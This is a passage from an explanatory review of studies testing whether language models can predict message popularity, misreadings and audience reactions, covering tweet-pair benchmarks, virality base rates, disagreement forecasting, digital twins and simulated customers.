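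Tan and colleagues also trained a classifier on the 10,000 most retweeted and 10,000 least retweeted tweets from an ordinary sample, and gave it follower counts and posting times. It distinguished the two groups with 98.8% accuracy, but was only about 55% accurate on pairs of tweets with the same author and link. Retraining it without follower counts didn't help. A model can therefore seem almost perfect at predicting popularity while detecting very little about the effect of wording. Jung and An gave each article its own term in their headline model to separate the effect of the wording from that of the article.

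Language models have since taken a similar test. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, introduced PersuasionBench, which includes pairs of tweets by the same company. The tweets in a pair are similar in content and at most 45 days apart, but one got many more likes. The researchers asked several models to pick it. They also took Vicuna-1.5, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 3 million tweets, partly by having it predict their likes. This table gives pair accuracy for companies absent from the training data and for tweets later than those in it:

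| Model | New companies | Later tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5, five examples in the prompt | 50.9% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 57.9% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o, ten examples | 61.9% | 59.7% |
| Vicuna-1.5, fine-tuned | 77.3% | 78.2% |

Across all the tests, GPT-4o scored 60–62% when given examples, while the fine-tuned versions of the 13-billion-parameter model scored 76–81%. As with headlines, a small model trained on what people did beat a larger one that was only prompted. Models newer than GPT-4o might narrow the gap.

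These percentages can't be compared directly with the 65.6% from the earlier study, whose pairs were more closely matched. In 45 days a company may launch a product or pay to promote one of its tweets, and the two tweets in a pair don't have to link to the same page. So some of the fine-tuned model's success may come from recognising which occasions attract likes. Likes also measure approval, and people often like a post without sharing it.

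The models did worse when they had to judge a single tweet. Singh and colleagues asked them whether its likes would fall in the bottom 30%, the middle 50% or the top 20%. GPT-4o was right 42–45% of the time and the best fine-tuned model 62%. The paper's baseline is random guessing, at 33%, but always answering "middle" would have scored 50% if the test tweets were split 30/50/20.

### Hashtags, trends and replies

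Later studies have tried to forecast popularity across many senders and topics, where a language model can't rely on comparing closely matched messages. It is often hard to tell how much a message's text improves these forecasts, because few of the studies compare the same forecast with and without the text.

*Forecasting the Buzz* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) forecast how many views each of 7,532 hashtags that had trended on Weibo, a Chinese social network, would get. When GPT-4o was shown a few examples, its ranking of the hashtags had a correlation of only 0.08 with the actual ranking. CatBoost, a conventional statistical method trained on earlier hashtags and their posting times, reached 0.33. This rose to 0.39 when CatBoost was also given a short assessment of each hashtag's topic, likely audience and timing, written by OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

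So the language model had some useful information that it could not turn into an accurate number by itself. But its assessments barely improved the size forecasts, which were typically off by a factor of about 2.8 with or without them. The forecasts also didn't use follower counts, so the text may have helped partly by indicating how famous the people involved were.

Public interest in a topic could explain why similar posts do well in one week and badly in another. Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals*, using 788,873 posts from ten Reddit communities. They combined the text of each post with the Wikipedia articles whose readership had jumped in the previous week. Their main score is the share of posts flagged as viral that did go viral, averaged over all possible thresholds for flagging a post. Random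 flagging would score about 0.10. A model they call "text only" scored 0.343, and the full model scored 0.358. Most of the gain came from adding the year as an input, and the Wikipedia trends added only 0.003.

The "text only" model also received the posting time, the community and its number of subscribers, so 0.343 doesn't measure prediction from text alone. None of the versions had information about the author's following. The researchers also split the posts at random instead of by date, so the models learned from posts published after some of the test posts, which a real forecaster couldn't do.

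*Reddit-V* (El-amrany, Brust and colleagues, 2025) collects over 27,000 Reddit posts, with their images, text and other information available before anyone reacts, and tests how well language models predict virality without being given examples. Models trained for the task did better, according to Somvanshi and colleagues' summary.

The clearest evidence on how much text improves forecasts comes from *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a model that forecasts the popularity of discussions on Reddit and Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter, using the text, the timing of early replies, and who replied to whom. They then removed one kind of information at a time in two Reddit communities. Without timing, the error in forecasting how many people would join a discussion rose by 21%. Without text, the error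 for likes rose by 16.5%, but forecasts of the discussion's size and shape became only slightly worse. What a post says seems to matter more for whether people approve of it than for how far the discussion spreads. The 16.5% overstates what a writer could learn from a draft, because the text included the early replies.

Waiting for early replies made a larger difference. On Reddit's futurology forum, the squared error in predicting the number of participants (on a logarithmic scale) fell from 1.86 with only the original post and its context to 0.44 with three hours of replies. The comparison is slightly uneven because some participants had already joined by then and the researchers left out discussions that had ended. On Bluesky, Sahu and colleagues also gave the early replies to language models, using prompts alone, prompts with similar examples, and fine-tuning. All of them did worse than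 the purpose-built model on every outcome.

Another approach is to simulate the network. PopSim, a system that *IntervenSim* (2026) describes briefly, predicts a post's popularity using language-model agents who interact with one another. This could in principle capture copying, which simulated readers who respond separately can't. But a single run would show only one possible outcome, like one of the eight music worlds, so a user would have to run the simulation many times and look at the range of outcomes. That range would be informative only if the agents copied one another about as much as people do.

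### Most alarms are false

Rarity makes hits hard to forecast even for a detector that sounds accurate. Suppose 1 post in 100 goes viral, and a detector catches 80% of those posts but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 10,000 posts, 100 go viral and the detector catches 80 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 ordinary posts. Only 80 of its 1,070 alarms are right, or about 7.5%. In general,

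$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f}$$

where *b* is the share of posts that go viral (the base rate), *h* is the share of viral posts that the detector catches and *f* is the share of ordinary posts that it wrongly flags. For half the alarms to be right, this detector would have to cut its false alarms from 10% of ordinary posts to about 0.8%.

The detector's overall accuracy is 89.9%, lower than the 99% a program would get by never flagging anything. *Large Language Models Are Natural Video Popularity Predictors* (2025) reports 85.5% accuracy from combining a language model with another neural network. How good that result is also depends on what share of the test videos were popular.

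The Reddit model with Wikipedia trends had an easier task, because 9.7% of its posts counted as viral. At the setting Somvanshi and colleagues preferred, it caught 53% of the viral posts, and 31.9% of the posts it flagged were viral. That is over three times the rate from flagging posts at random, and could help an editor looking for posts to review. If only 1% of posts had been viral, and the model had caught the same share of them and wrongly flagged the same share of the rest, about 4% of the posts it flagged would have been viral.

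A writer choosing between two versions of a post doesn't have this problem, because one version will usually do better, and picking it even 65% of the time improves on guessing. Models can help predict which version will do better, as long as the sender, subject and time of posting stay the same. It is mostly impossible to predict whether either version will be a hit before people start sharing it. A publisher who wants hits would do better to post several things and promote whichever one spreads fastest at first.

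## Can models foresee how a message will be misread?

To forecast a misreading, a model has to predict that a reader will take a message to mean something the writer did not intend. Websites do not log readers' interpretations the way they log clicks.

There is much less evidence on whether models can foresee misreadings than on whether they can predict persuasion or clicks. Researchers have collections of persuasion experiments and headline tests, but no comparable record of how audiences interpreted public messages. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as rating sarcasm, resolving ambiguous sentences and predicting comments on the news.

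### How readers reach a different meaning

The philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed speech act theory, which distinguishes the literal utterance, the intent or social action behind it, and its effect on the listener (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026, *Handle with CARE*). "Claim your dose today" is grammatically an order, but UCLA Health meant it as an invitation and hoped that patients would book. Patients see only the words, so they have to infer the intention, partly from what they already believe about the sender.

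Bayes' rule gives a simple model of this inference:

$$P(m \mid w) = \frac{P(w \mid m)\,P(m)}{\sum_{m'} P(w \mid m')\,P(m')}$$

Here *m* is a possible intention and *w* is the wording. *P(m)* is how likely the reader thought that intention was before reading, and *P(w | m)* is how likely someone with that intention is to choose those words.

Suppose a scammer is five times as likely as a hospital to write "Claim your dose today". One patient is expecting a text from UCLA Health and puts the chance of a scam at 5% before reading it. The wording raises her estimate to 21%, and she probably still taps the link. Another patient has had several fake delivery notices this month, so he starts at 50%. The same wording raises his estimate to 83%, and he deletes the text. If the hospital added his doctor's name, which a scammer might be only a tenth as likely as the hospital to include, his estimate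 would fall to 33%.

A model can learn from other texts which phrases sound like scams. To forecast how many patients will delete this message, it also needs information on how many are as wary as the second patient, and the draft doesn't contain that.

Even a reader who trusts the writer can misread ambiguous wording. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, includes an exchange in which one person promises a lot of backstory and the other replies, "Drop the lore man." The reply could be a request to share the backstory or to leave it out. A reader who doesn't know that "drop" is slang for releasing something will see only the second meaning.

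Missing background can also change how people read ordinary words. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people take the same phrase of uncertainty to mean a higher probability when the event is common or, between two equally common events, for the one with worse consequences. So a doctor who knows a side effect is rare may write "possible" and mean something much less likely than the patient imagines.

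Writing also leaves out the voice. "We never said your flight was cancelled" is a plain denial with the stress on "never", but stressing "we" suggests that someone else said so. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026), which uses audiobook recordings, concludes that "text can only determine a reading, not the reading".

Pictures can give a message an unintended meaning even when its words are clear. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* (2026) describes a poster the British government published in January 2021 to urge people to stay at home and save lives. The drawings showed women teaching children, cleaning and looking after the family, while the only man relaxed on a sofa. The public took it as a message about who does the housework, and the government withdrew it within days.

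### Listing the possible readings

To prevent misreadings, a writer first needs to know what else the draft could mean. Language models explain sentences fluently, but they tend to give only one interpretation.

*Trick or Neat* (2025) tested models on sentences with the same structure as "Staff should help customers with tablets", where either the staff or the customers could have the tablets. Most models did poorly at identifying which sentences were ambiguous, and some tended to answer "yes" whatever the sentence. Yet a simple classifier could reliably separate ambiguous sentences from clear ones using the models' internal activity, so the models had information about the ambiguity that their answers didn't reflect.

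Asking a model for every reading of a message helps only partly. *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025), a study of database questions, reports that models asked to list all the meanings usually give only the most straightforward ones, which a writer is most likely to have thought of already. More recent models still have this problem, at least on hard cases. When asked in *The LALA Benchmark* what "Drop the lore man" implied, Gemini mentioned the other meaning of "drop" but dismissed it.

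Models also settle on one reading when people ask about someone's behaviour. For *What Did They Mean?* (2026), Yuan, Han and colleagues wrote 24 prompts about situations that the evidence could not resolve, such as a supervisor who had turned cold without explanation. They gave each prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025, and one researcher coded every answer. They counted only 9 of the 72 answers as leaving the question open, but the paper's breakdown by model implies that at most 3 did. Both numbers are low, but the standard was strict, because an answer failed if its advice made sense under only one interpretation, even if it said "maybe" throughout. The prompts also asked for help interpreting the situation, not for a list of possibilities, so the result describes what models do by default.

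### Estimating how many people will take each reading

A writer can't tell from a list of possible readings which ones matter. A reading that occurs to one person in a thousand may be harmless in a newsletter but serious in a safety warning.

An average can hide the different ways people read a word such as "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers that 19 models gave for 11 expressions of probability with results pooled from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did. On average, they took "possible" to mean about 51%, compared with 37% for people. But people's answers cluster near zero and near 50%, so 37% describes hardly anyone. Some patients will read "side effects are possible" as almost no risk and others as about a 50% chance.

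"Possible" was also the expression on which the models disagreed most with one another, so disagreement between models may be an easy way to spot words that readers will interpret differently. However, the study tested single words without context. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and others in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when it was attached to a statement they treated as true. People do this too, but much less. A model that treats a health warning as true could therefore overestimate how strong the warning sounds to readers.

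The best evidence on forecasting how readers will disagree comes from a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third. In one of its datasets, four to six observers rated how sarcastic a reply was, from 1 to 6. When Steve said "hi!" and the reply was "hi", two observers chose 1, one chose 2 and one chose 3. In another dataset, about five judges per reply decided whether replies on Twitter and Reddit, in nine languages, were ironic. Teams had to forecast both the spread of answers and the answer each person would give.

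| Forecaster | Spread of sarcasm ratings: distance from the real one | Share calling a reply ironic: average error | One judge's answer on irony: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.54 | 34 points | 49.9% |
| Most frequent answer in the training data | 1.17 | 26 points | 31.6% |
| Winning system, Opt-ICL | 0.75 | 21 points | 28.9% |

The sarcasm column shows how many points, on average, the forecast answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. Opt-ICL, a language model fine-tuned on each dataset, did clearly better on sarcasm than a forecast that ignored the text. On irony its advantage was small, and no other team was significantly better than the simple baseline at forecasting individual judges.

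Part of the error in forecasting irony comes from having so few judges. If 30% of all readers would call a reply ironic, a forecast of exactly 30% would still differ from the share in a random group of five by about 17 points on average. The 21-point error is therefore less bad than it looks, although we can't tell from these data how much better a forecast could be.

There is also a limit on forecasting one reader from the text alone. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* sets it out for spoken stress, and the same reasoning applies to any interpretation. If a share *p* with subscript *l* of readers choose reading *l*, then

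$$\text{two readers agree: } \sum_l p_l^2 \qquad\qquad \text{best forecast of one reader: } \max_l p_l$$

If readers split 70 to 30 between two readings of a message, two readers picked at random will agree 58% of the time. A forecaster who knows the split can predict a reader's interpretation at most 70% of the time, by always naming the majority reading, and can do better only by knowing the particular reader. Opt-ICL's developers found that including each judge's earlier answers in the prompt produced large gains, while demographic details added almost nothing. Another team, using a smaller model, did gain from knowing judges' nationality and ethnicity, but every judge in the test had also appeared in the training data. An organisation writing to strangers has no earlier answers from them to use.

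Forecasting the amount of disagreement is not enough either. For a yes-or-no judgement, researchers often measure disagreement by the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people who answer yes. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that the variance is the same whether that share is 20% or 80%. A model could therefore forecast the disagreement over a joke exactly while predicting that 80% of readers will find it offensive when only 20% do.

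The same paper notes that developers optimise models to give the majority's answer, which may lead the models to underestimate minority readings. In *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (2025), people and models read sentences in which a description could apply to either of two nouns, as in "the assistant of the senator who resigned". People applied it to the first noun 26.8% of the time, while Claude 3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did so 15–20% of the time. A writer relying on those models would have underestimated how often people chose the less common reading.

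*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested whether six features of a text, including hedging and conditional language, were associated with disagreement among human coders. Only length had a statistically significant association, with coders disagreeing more about longer texts.

### Traders reading the European Central Bank

Financial markets offer a rare chance to check forecasts of disagreement against what people do. When investors interpret an announcement differently, they trade on their interpretations and prices swing.

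Collodel (2025), in *Interpreting the Interpreter*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash simulate 30 traders reading the transcript of each European Central Bank press conference. The traders differed in risk tolerance, biases and style of analysis, and each predicted interest rates over three horizons. The paper used the spread of the 30 forecasts as its prediction of disagreement. An updated version covers 293 conferences up to March 2026, though the prices used for comparison start only in 2005.

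Collodel compared the predicted disagreement with how widely market interest rates ranged the following day. The rank correlation was 0.53 for two-year rates, 0.46 for ten-year rates and 0.38 for three-month rates. Simpler measures of the text, such as its readability or the number of hedging words, never got above 0.23. Volatility before the conference explained 25% of the variation in volatility afterwards, and adding the simulated disagreement raised this to 38%.

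As with persuasion, the model was better at ranking volatility than at predicting its size. Its predictions were too high until Collodel added the volatility around the previous three conferences to the prompt. That cut the average error by 41% for ten-year rates and 19% for two-year rates, but made no clear difference to the ranking. Single runs were unreliable, so Collodel averaged ten.

Some of the correlation could reflect what Gemini had learned about past crises. On ten conferences held after its training data ended, the correlation was still 0.43. But this figure pools the three horizons, and longer-term rates tend to have more simulated disagreement and more real volatility, which alone would produce some correlation.

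Using the method on a draft has two other problems. First, prices also move for reasons unrelated to wording. In March 2026 they swung far more than the simulation predicted, mainly because conflict in the Middle East suddenly escalated. Second, the transcripts include the answers to journalists' questions, which the bank doesn't have when it is drafting its statement, so Collodel's results don't show how well the simulation would work on the prepared statement alone.

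### When one word changes the meaning

Writers often fix a misreading by changing a word or two, so a useful simulation has to respond to small edits. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 short descriptions of moral and immoral acts, each reworded to change its meaning while keeping most of its words. Each of 374 Americans rated either the originals or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four language models rated both.

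| Change of wording | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to "shame" him → to "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to free "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The models' ratings had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with people's on the original wording, but only 0.46 to 0.64 on the new wording. The edits moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, compared with 1.25 for Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. The close match on familiar texts had hidden how little the models responded to the change in meaning.

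The scenarios were deliberately odd and all four models are now old, so current models may do much better, though they still seem to have some of the same problem. *The LALA Benchmark*, from October 2026, reports that models still overlook changes of tense and alterations to well-known passages, and give the familiar interpretation instead. If a writer corrects a phrase and the simulated reaction stays the same, the correction may have failed or the model may have missed it. The writer can check quickly by reversing the meaning of the sentence, which should change the reaction a great deal.

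Models look more reliable when they judge tone against a stated standard. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts, laypeople and three language models assessed 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They judged, for example, whether a reply showed understanding or encouraged the other person to say more. According to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), the models did almost as well as the experts and much better than the laypeople.

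A hospital could reasonably use such a model to check a letter against good practice. But most of its patients are laypeople, and the study found that laypeople judge empathy differently from experts. A model that matches the experts' judgments could therefore approve a letter that patients find cold. The study also compared outside judges, so it didn't measure how the people who had asked for support felt about the replies.

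### Naming the objections

Readers sometimes understand what a message says but object to the intent they see behind it. *Misinfo Reaction Frames* (2021), an early attempt to forecast this, trained small language models to predict from a headline what readers would think the writer intended, how they would react and how likely the story was to spread.

*Can LLMs Think Like Consumers?* (Wang, Li and Lin, 2026) introduces ConsumerSimBench, the largest recent test, which is built from 1,553 topics that trended on the Chinese social network RedNote in 2025. A model reads a neutral description of an event and writes 10 to 30 comments that the public might make. A second model then checks whether these comments cover the points that real users raised about the event. The benchmark contains 23,122 such points in total. For a product recall, one point is that the company's apology lacks sincerity.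 A comment that the public relations team must have written the apology would cover this point, but a comment that only expresses dislike of the brand would not.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 13 models and covered 47.8% of the points. The average hides a large difference between kinds of reaction:

| Kind of point | Covered by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Missed by all 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| What people praised | 61.2% | 18.8% |
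| Emotions they expressed | 56.9% | 19.4% |
| Flashpoints that set off the discussion | 38.9% | 49.3% |
| What people criticised | 31.1% | 41.6% |

The models were weakest at predicting what people would object to, which is what a worried company would want to know. When the outdoor brand Arc'teryx put on a fireworks display, for instance, concern about environmental damage grew into a public relations crisis. The models usually wrote comments that suited the topic but missed the specific detail that drew criticism. Consulting several models would help only partly, because 41.6% of the criticisms appeared in none of the 13 sets of comments.

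More elaborate prompting had mixed results. When Wang and colleagues told four models to reason through theories of social behaviour before writing, all four scored lower, by 3.5 points on average. Having several agents look for missing angles and revise the comments raised one model's score by 4.7 points and another's by 1.8.

Some reactions in the benchmark depended on memes or recent events that the description didn't mention, which makes the task harder than checking a draft. But the benchmark is easier in one way, because it doesn't penalise false alarms. A model that predicted five real objections and twenty imaginary ones would get full credit for the five, whereas a writer using the model would have to consider all twenty-five. The scores also don't measure how many people raised each objection, and the leaderboard has no human entry, so it's unclear whether a marketing team would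 do better.

Models' weakness on criticism may come partly from assuming too much goodwill. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found that five models attributed more helpful and less hostile motives to acts of disclosure than people did, though the models' overall moral judgements broadly resembled people's. A simulated reader with this bias would be less likely than a real reader to suspect that an apology is a tactic.

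Describing the audience doesn't reliably fix this. Wen and colleagues compared simulated comments with 9,947 real ones from 207 Reddit communities on COVID-19 news. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro which community it was writing for made its estimates of communities' general attitudes much more accurate, but for particular stories, the share of simulated comments with the right attitude (positive, negative or mixed) rose only from 59% to 63%. For the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, that share went from 63% to 62%.

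Pretests with real people also miss objections, especially uncommon ones. If 10% of readers would find a phrase insulting, there is a 59% chance that five testers will include none of those readers. With 30 testers the chance falls to about 4%, but few organisations can test every draft on 30 people.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built a tool called Echo to address this gap, and uses the British poster to explain why. An official pastes in a draft announcement, and personas respond as different kinds of Singaporeans might. The developers based the personas on transcripts of real focus groups, so that the responses trace back to opinions people have expressed. Echo also examines the pictures that go with a text.

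GovTech tested simulated personas on an announcement of $2 billion over three years to help employers raise low wages. A small-business owner persona objected to the cost, the regulation and the effect on staffing. A "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change once the three years were over. Officials could answer the business owner's objections by explaining more clearly what support employers would get and when, but better wording won't remove the intellectual's objection because it is about the policy itself.

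GovTech's rule is that personas "generate hypotheses, not conclusions", and are meant to sharpen focus groups without replacing them. This suits what the models can do, since a false alarm does little harm if the next step is to ask a few real people about it. But a lack of concerns from the personas is weak evidence that a message is safe, because even the best model on ConsumerSimBench missed more than two-thirds of the criticisms people made.

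## Whose reactions do models get wrong?

A simulated audience can have the right average reaction even if many of its members react wrongly. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans approve of a city's announcement about a new bus lane. In an audience split evenly between the parties, 50% approve. If a language model makes every simulated Democrat approve and every simulated Republican object, overall approval is still 50%. But a writer relying on this forecast might stop trying to persuade Republicans, nearly half of whom already approve.

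The overall amount of disagreement doesn't reveal the mistake either. For a yes-or-no reaction, the variance is the sum of two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \sum_g w_g\,p_g(1-p_g) + \sum_g w_g\,(p_g-\bar p)^2$$

Here *w_g* is a group's share of the audience, *p_g* is the share of that group that approves, and *p̄* is the share of the whole audience that approves. The first sum measures disagreement within groups, and the second measures disagreement between them. The total is 0.25 for both the real and the simulated audience, but 0.2475 of it comes from disagreement within the parties in the real audience, while all of it comes from disagreement between the parties in the simulated one.

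This example combines two common errors. Models make the members of a group more alike than they really are, and they exaggerate the differences between groups. A third error is making simulated people too quick to approve, trust or show interest. This usually makes the average reaction too favourable, and it does most harm when the writer needs to hear from people who would say no.

These errors can cancel out when a forecast compares answers with and without a message, which may be why GPT-4's forecasts of treatment effects were broadly accurate across demographic groups.

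### Too alike within groups, too different between them

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured the first two errors. In the study, 1,052 Americans answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. A model then answered for each person, using only demographic facts such as age, race and politics. The current version of the paper uses a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5.

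The standard deviation of the simulated answers was only 70% of that of the real answers. The simulated people were also much more consistently liberal or conservative. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among real participants and 0.57 among simulated ones. The model gave the same answer as the real person 60.4% of the time. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would have been right 59.3% of the time, so the demographic facts improved accuracy very little.

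Both errors could come from choosing the most likely answer for each person. If 55% of Democrats approve of the bus lane, "approve" is the best guess for any one Democrat, but making that guess for all of them predicts 100% approval. If 45% of Republicans approve, the same method predicts that none do.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found a similar pattern when it compared answers from digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, and on some questions nearly all of them gave the same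 answer. A company that tested an announcement this way could see almost no dissent and wrongly conclude that its customers agree.

However, models sometimes understate differences between groups. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared persona answers from three leading models with ten surveys of Americans and Canadians on seven topics, including health, crime and technology. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others. On specific questions, they exaggerated differences by education, sex and race but erased differences in lived experience, such as access to services. They also rarely identified which groups differed most. A user therefore can't correct the answers by shrinking every gap by the same factor, as one can with exaggerated treatment effects.

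Overall, the models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. This can happen even when a model gets the direction of the difference between groups right. In the bus-lane example, forecasting 50% for both parties would miss each by 5 points, while forecasting 62% for Democrats and 38% for Republicans would miss each by 7. Describing the reader to the model can therefore make a forecast worse, as it may have done for the persona panel that was less accurate than a generic reader on Upworthy headlines.

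Ratto also found that the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. A government office that used the models to forecast how benefit claimants would react to a message would therefore get less accurate forecasts.

### Digital twins and their humans

Digital twins should have fewer of these problems, because each is built from one person's own answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 19 sub-studies, which measured 164 outcomes, on people who had completed the Twin-2K-500 questionnaire. The people and their twins answered new questions, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

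Peng and colleagues scored accuracy by how far a twin's answer was from its human's, as a share of the scale. Missing by one point on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83%. They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's. These are the averages for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
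| None, random answers without a model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None, the model's own answer | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Full questionnaire | 74.8% | 0.20 |

An accuracy of about 75% is only about 12 points above the 62.9% that random answers score. Giving the model the full questionnaire improved accuracy by only 1.4 points over giving it nothing, and was not detectably better than giving it the demographic facts.

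It helped more with ranking people, though a correlation of 0.20 is still low. If the answers follow a bell curve, comparing two people's twins would show which person is keener on something about 56% of the time. The twins' average answers also missed the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues liken to the error from surveying only about ten people. Creating thousands more twins wouldn't remove this error, because the twins share it.

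Part of the problem is that people are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the same questionnaires plus other participants' answers to the new questions. It needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, and even with 650 its correlation stayed below 0.29. So the twins ranked people about as well as a conventional model trained on a small survey, without anyone answering the new questions.

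Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers. The first, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Less varied guesses aren't necessarily worse guesses about individuals, because a forecast that has a correlation of *r* with people's answers makes the smallest squared errors when its standard deviation is *r* times theirs. With a correlation of 0.20, the best guesses would be only a fifth as varied as the answers. But counting these guesses as votes will produce a misleading poll.

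The second distortion is stereotyping. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed on average by 0.13 from those of demographic personas and by 0.25 from those of the people they were modeled on. Some of the gap between the twins and these people is unavoidable, because people's answers include moods and slips that no forecast can capture. Even so, adding hundreds of a person's own answers moved the twins surprisingly little from the demographic personas.

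The third is representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, and moderate religious attendance.

The other two distortions concern the content of the answers. Twins had ideological biases in favour of both people and technology. They were more likely than their human counterparts to answer that people can be trusted, and their answers were more favourable to the use of algorithms in hiring. Twins could therefore overstate how well job applicants would receive an employer's announcement that software will screen them.

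Twins were also hyper-rational, meaning better informed and more logical than people. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to show perfect knowledge. They didn't show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes people favour the option it resembles. The twins' knowledge is a serious problem for anyone checking whether a notice is clear, because a twin that already knows how a surcharge works can't show where a customer will get confused.

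The twins did sometimes behave irrationally in famous experiments. They showed a strong default effect (a tendency to keep the preselected option) in a classic experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect the model had learned the classic result from its training data.

### Likes and dislikes in Serbia

Most of these outcomes are survey answers. In *LLM Agents Predict Social Media Reactions but Do Not Outperform Text Classifiers*, Bojic, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) asked 27 language models to predict how particular people would react to particular posts. The 1,511 Serbian participants each reacted to 56 posts by liking, disliking, commenting, sharing or doing nothing. The researchers gave the models personas based on each person's survey answers, at three levels of detail.

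In the first study, the models were right 70.7% of the time. This figure makes no allowance for lucky guesses, so the second study asked only whether a person would like or dislike a post, and scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient. This is the correlation between the forecast and the actual reaction when each has only two possible values. If likes and dislikes are equally common in both, it equals

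$$\text{MCC} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

so guessing scores 0.

The language models scored 0.29, equivalent to 64.5% accuracy in the balanced case, while a simple text classifier scored 0.36, equivalent to 68%. The classifier used TF-IDF, a decades-old method that counts the words in a text and gives more weight to unusual ones. It was trained on examples of people's reactions, whereas the language models had no training for the task. Its higher score is therefore stronger evidence that reaction data is useful than that the classifier understands people. This matches the results for headlines and tweets.

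Bojic's website about the study, *Can you out-predict the AI?*, adds that richer personas barely helped, while the choice of model changed accuracy by up to 13 points. The models also predicted reactions to positive posts more accurately (67.9%) than reactions to negative ones (54.8%). If the pattern holds outside Serbia, an organisation would get a less accurate forecast for bad news than for good news.

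### Customers who aren't interested

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) measured agreeableness against real purchases, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a language model the customer's profile and the conversation so far, and had it write the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

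Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. In the same group, 21.9% of real messages weighed up a purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. Real non-buyers tended to say they were busy and then stop replying, while simulated ones asked about the price. The model overstated customers' interest, but not the number of sales. This makes pushy tactics look better than they are. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered buying 75% of the time and real customers 45%.

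Chen also scored each message on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages' scores were 0.40 too high for non-buyers and 0.09 too high for buyers. Chen attributes this difference to the model's inability to represent people who are losing interest.

However, some of the difference comes from grouping customers in hindsight. Suppose two customers have had identical conversations so far. One replies "How much is it?" and later buys, while the other replies "I'm busy" and doesn't. A perfect forecaster who can't see the future would give each reply a 50% chance. This forecast overestimates the non-buyer's interest and underestimates the buyer's, so even a perfect simulation would look more over-optimistic about non-buyers than about buyers. But its errors would average zero overall, whereas Chen's simulated customers were too keen in both groups, so some of their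 error is real agreeableness.

Chen tried to fix the bias by telling the model that the customer might be uninterested, curt or impatient. This cut the overall bias to about a fifth of its original size, but barely reduced the difference between buyers and non-buyers. Chen concludes that better prompting can't solve the problem. But a simulation that was accurate on average would still show some difference of this kind, so the instruction may have worked better than Chen thinks, and it is easy to try.

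### Where the errors come from

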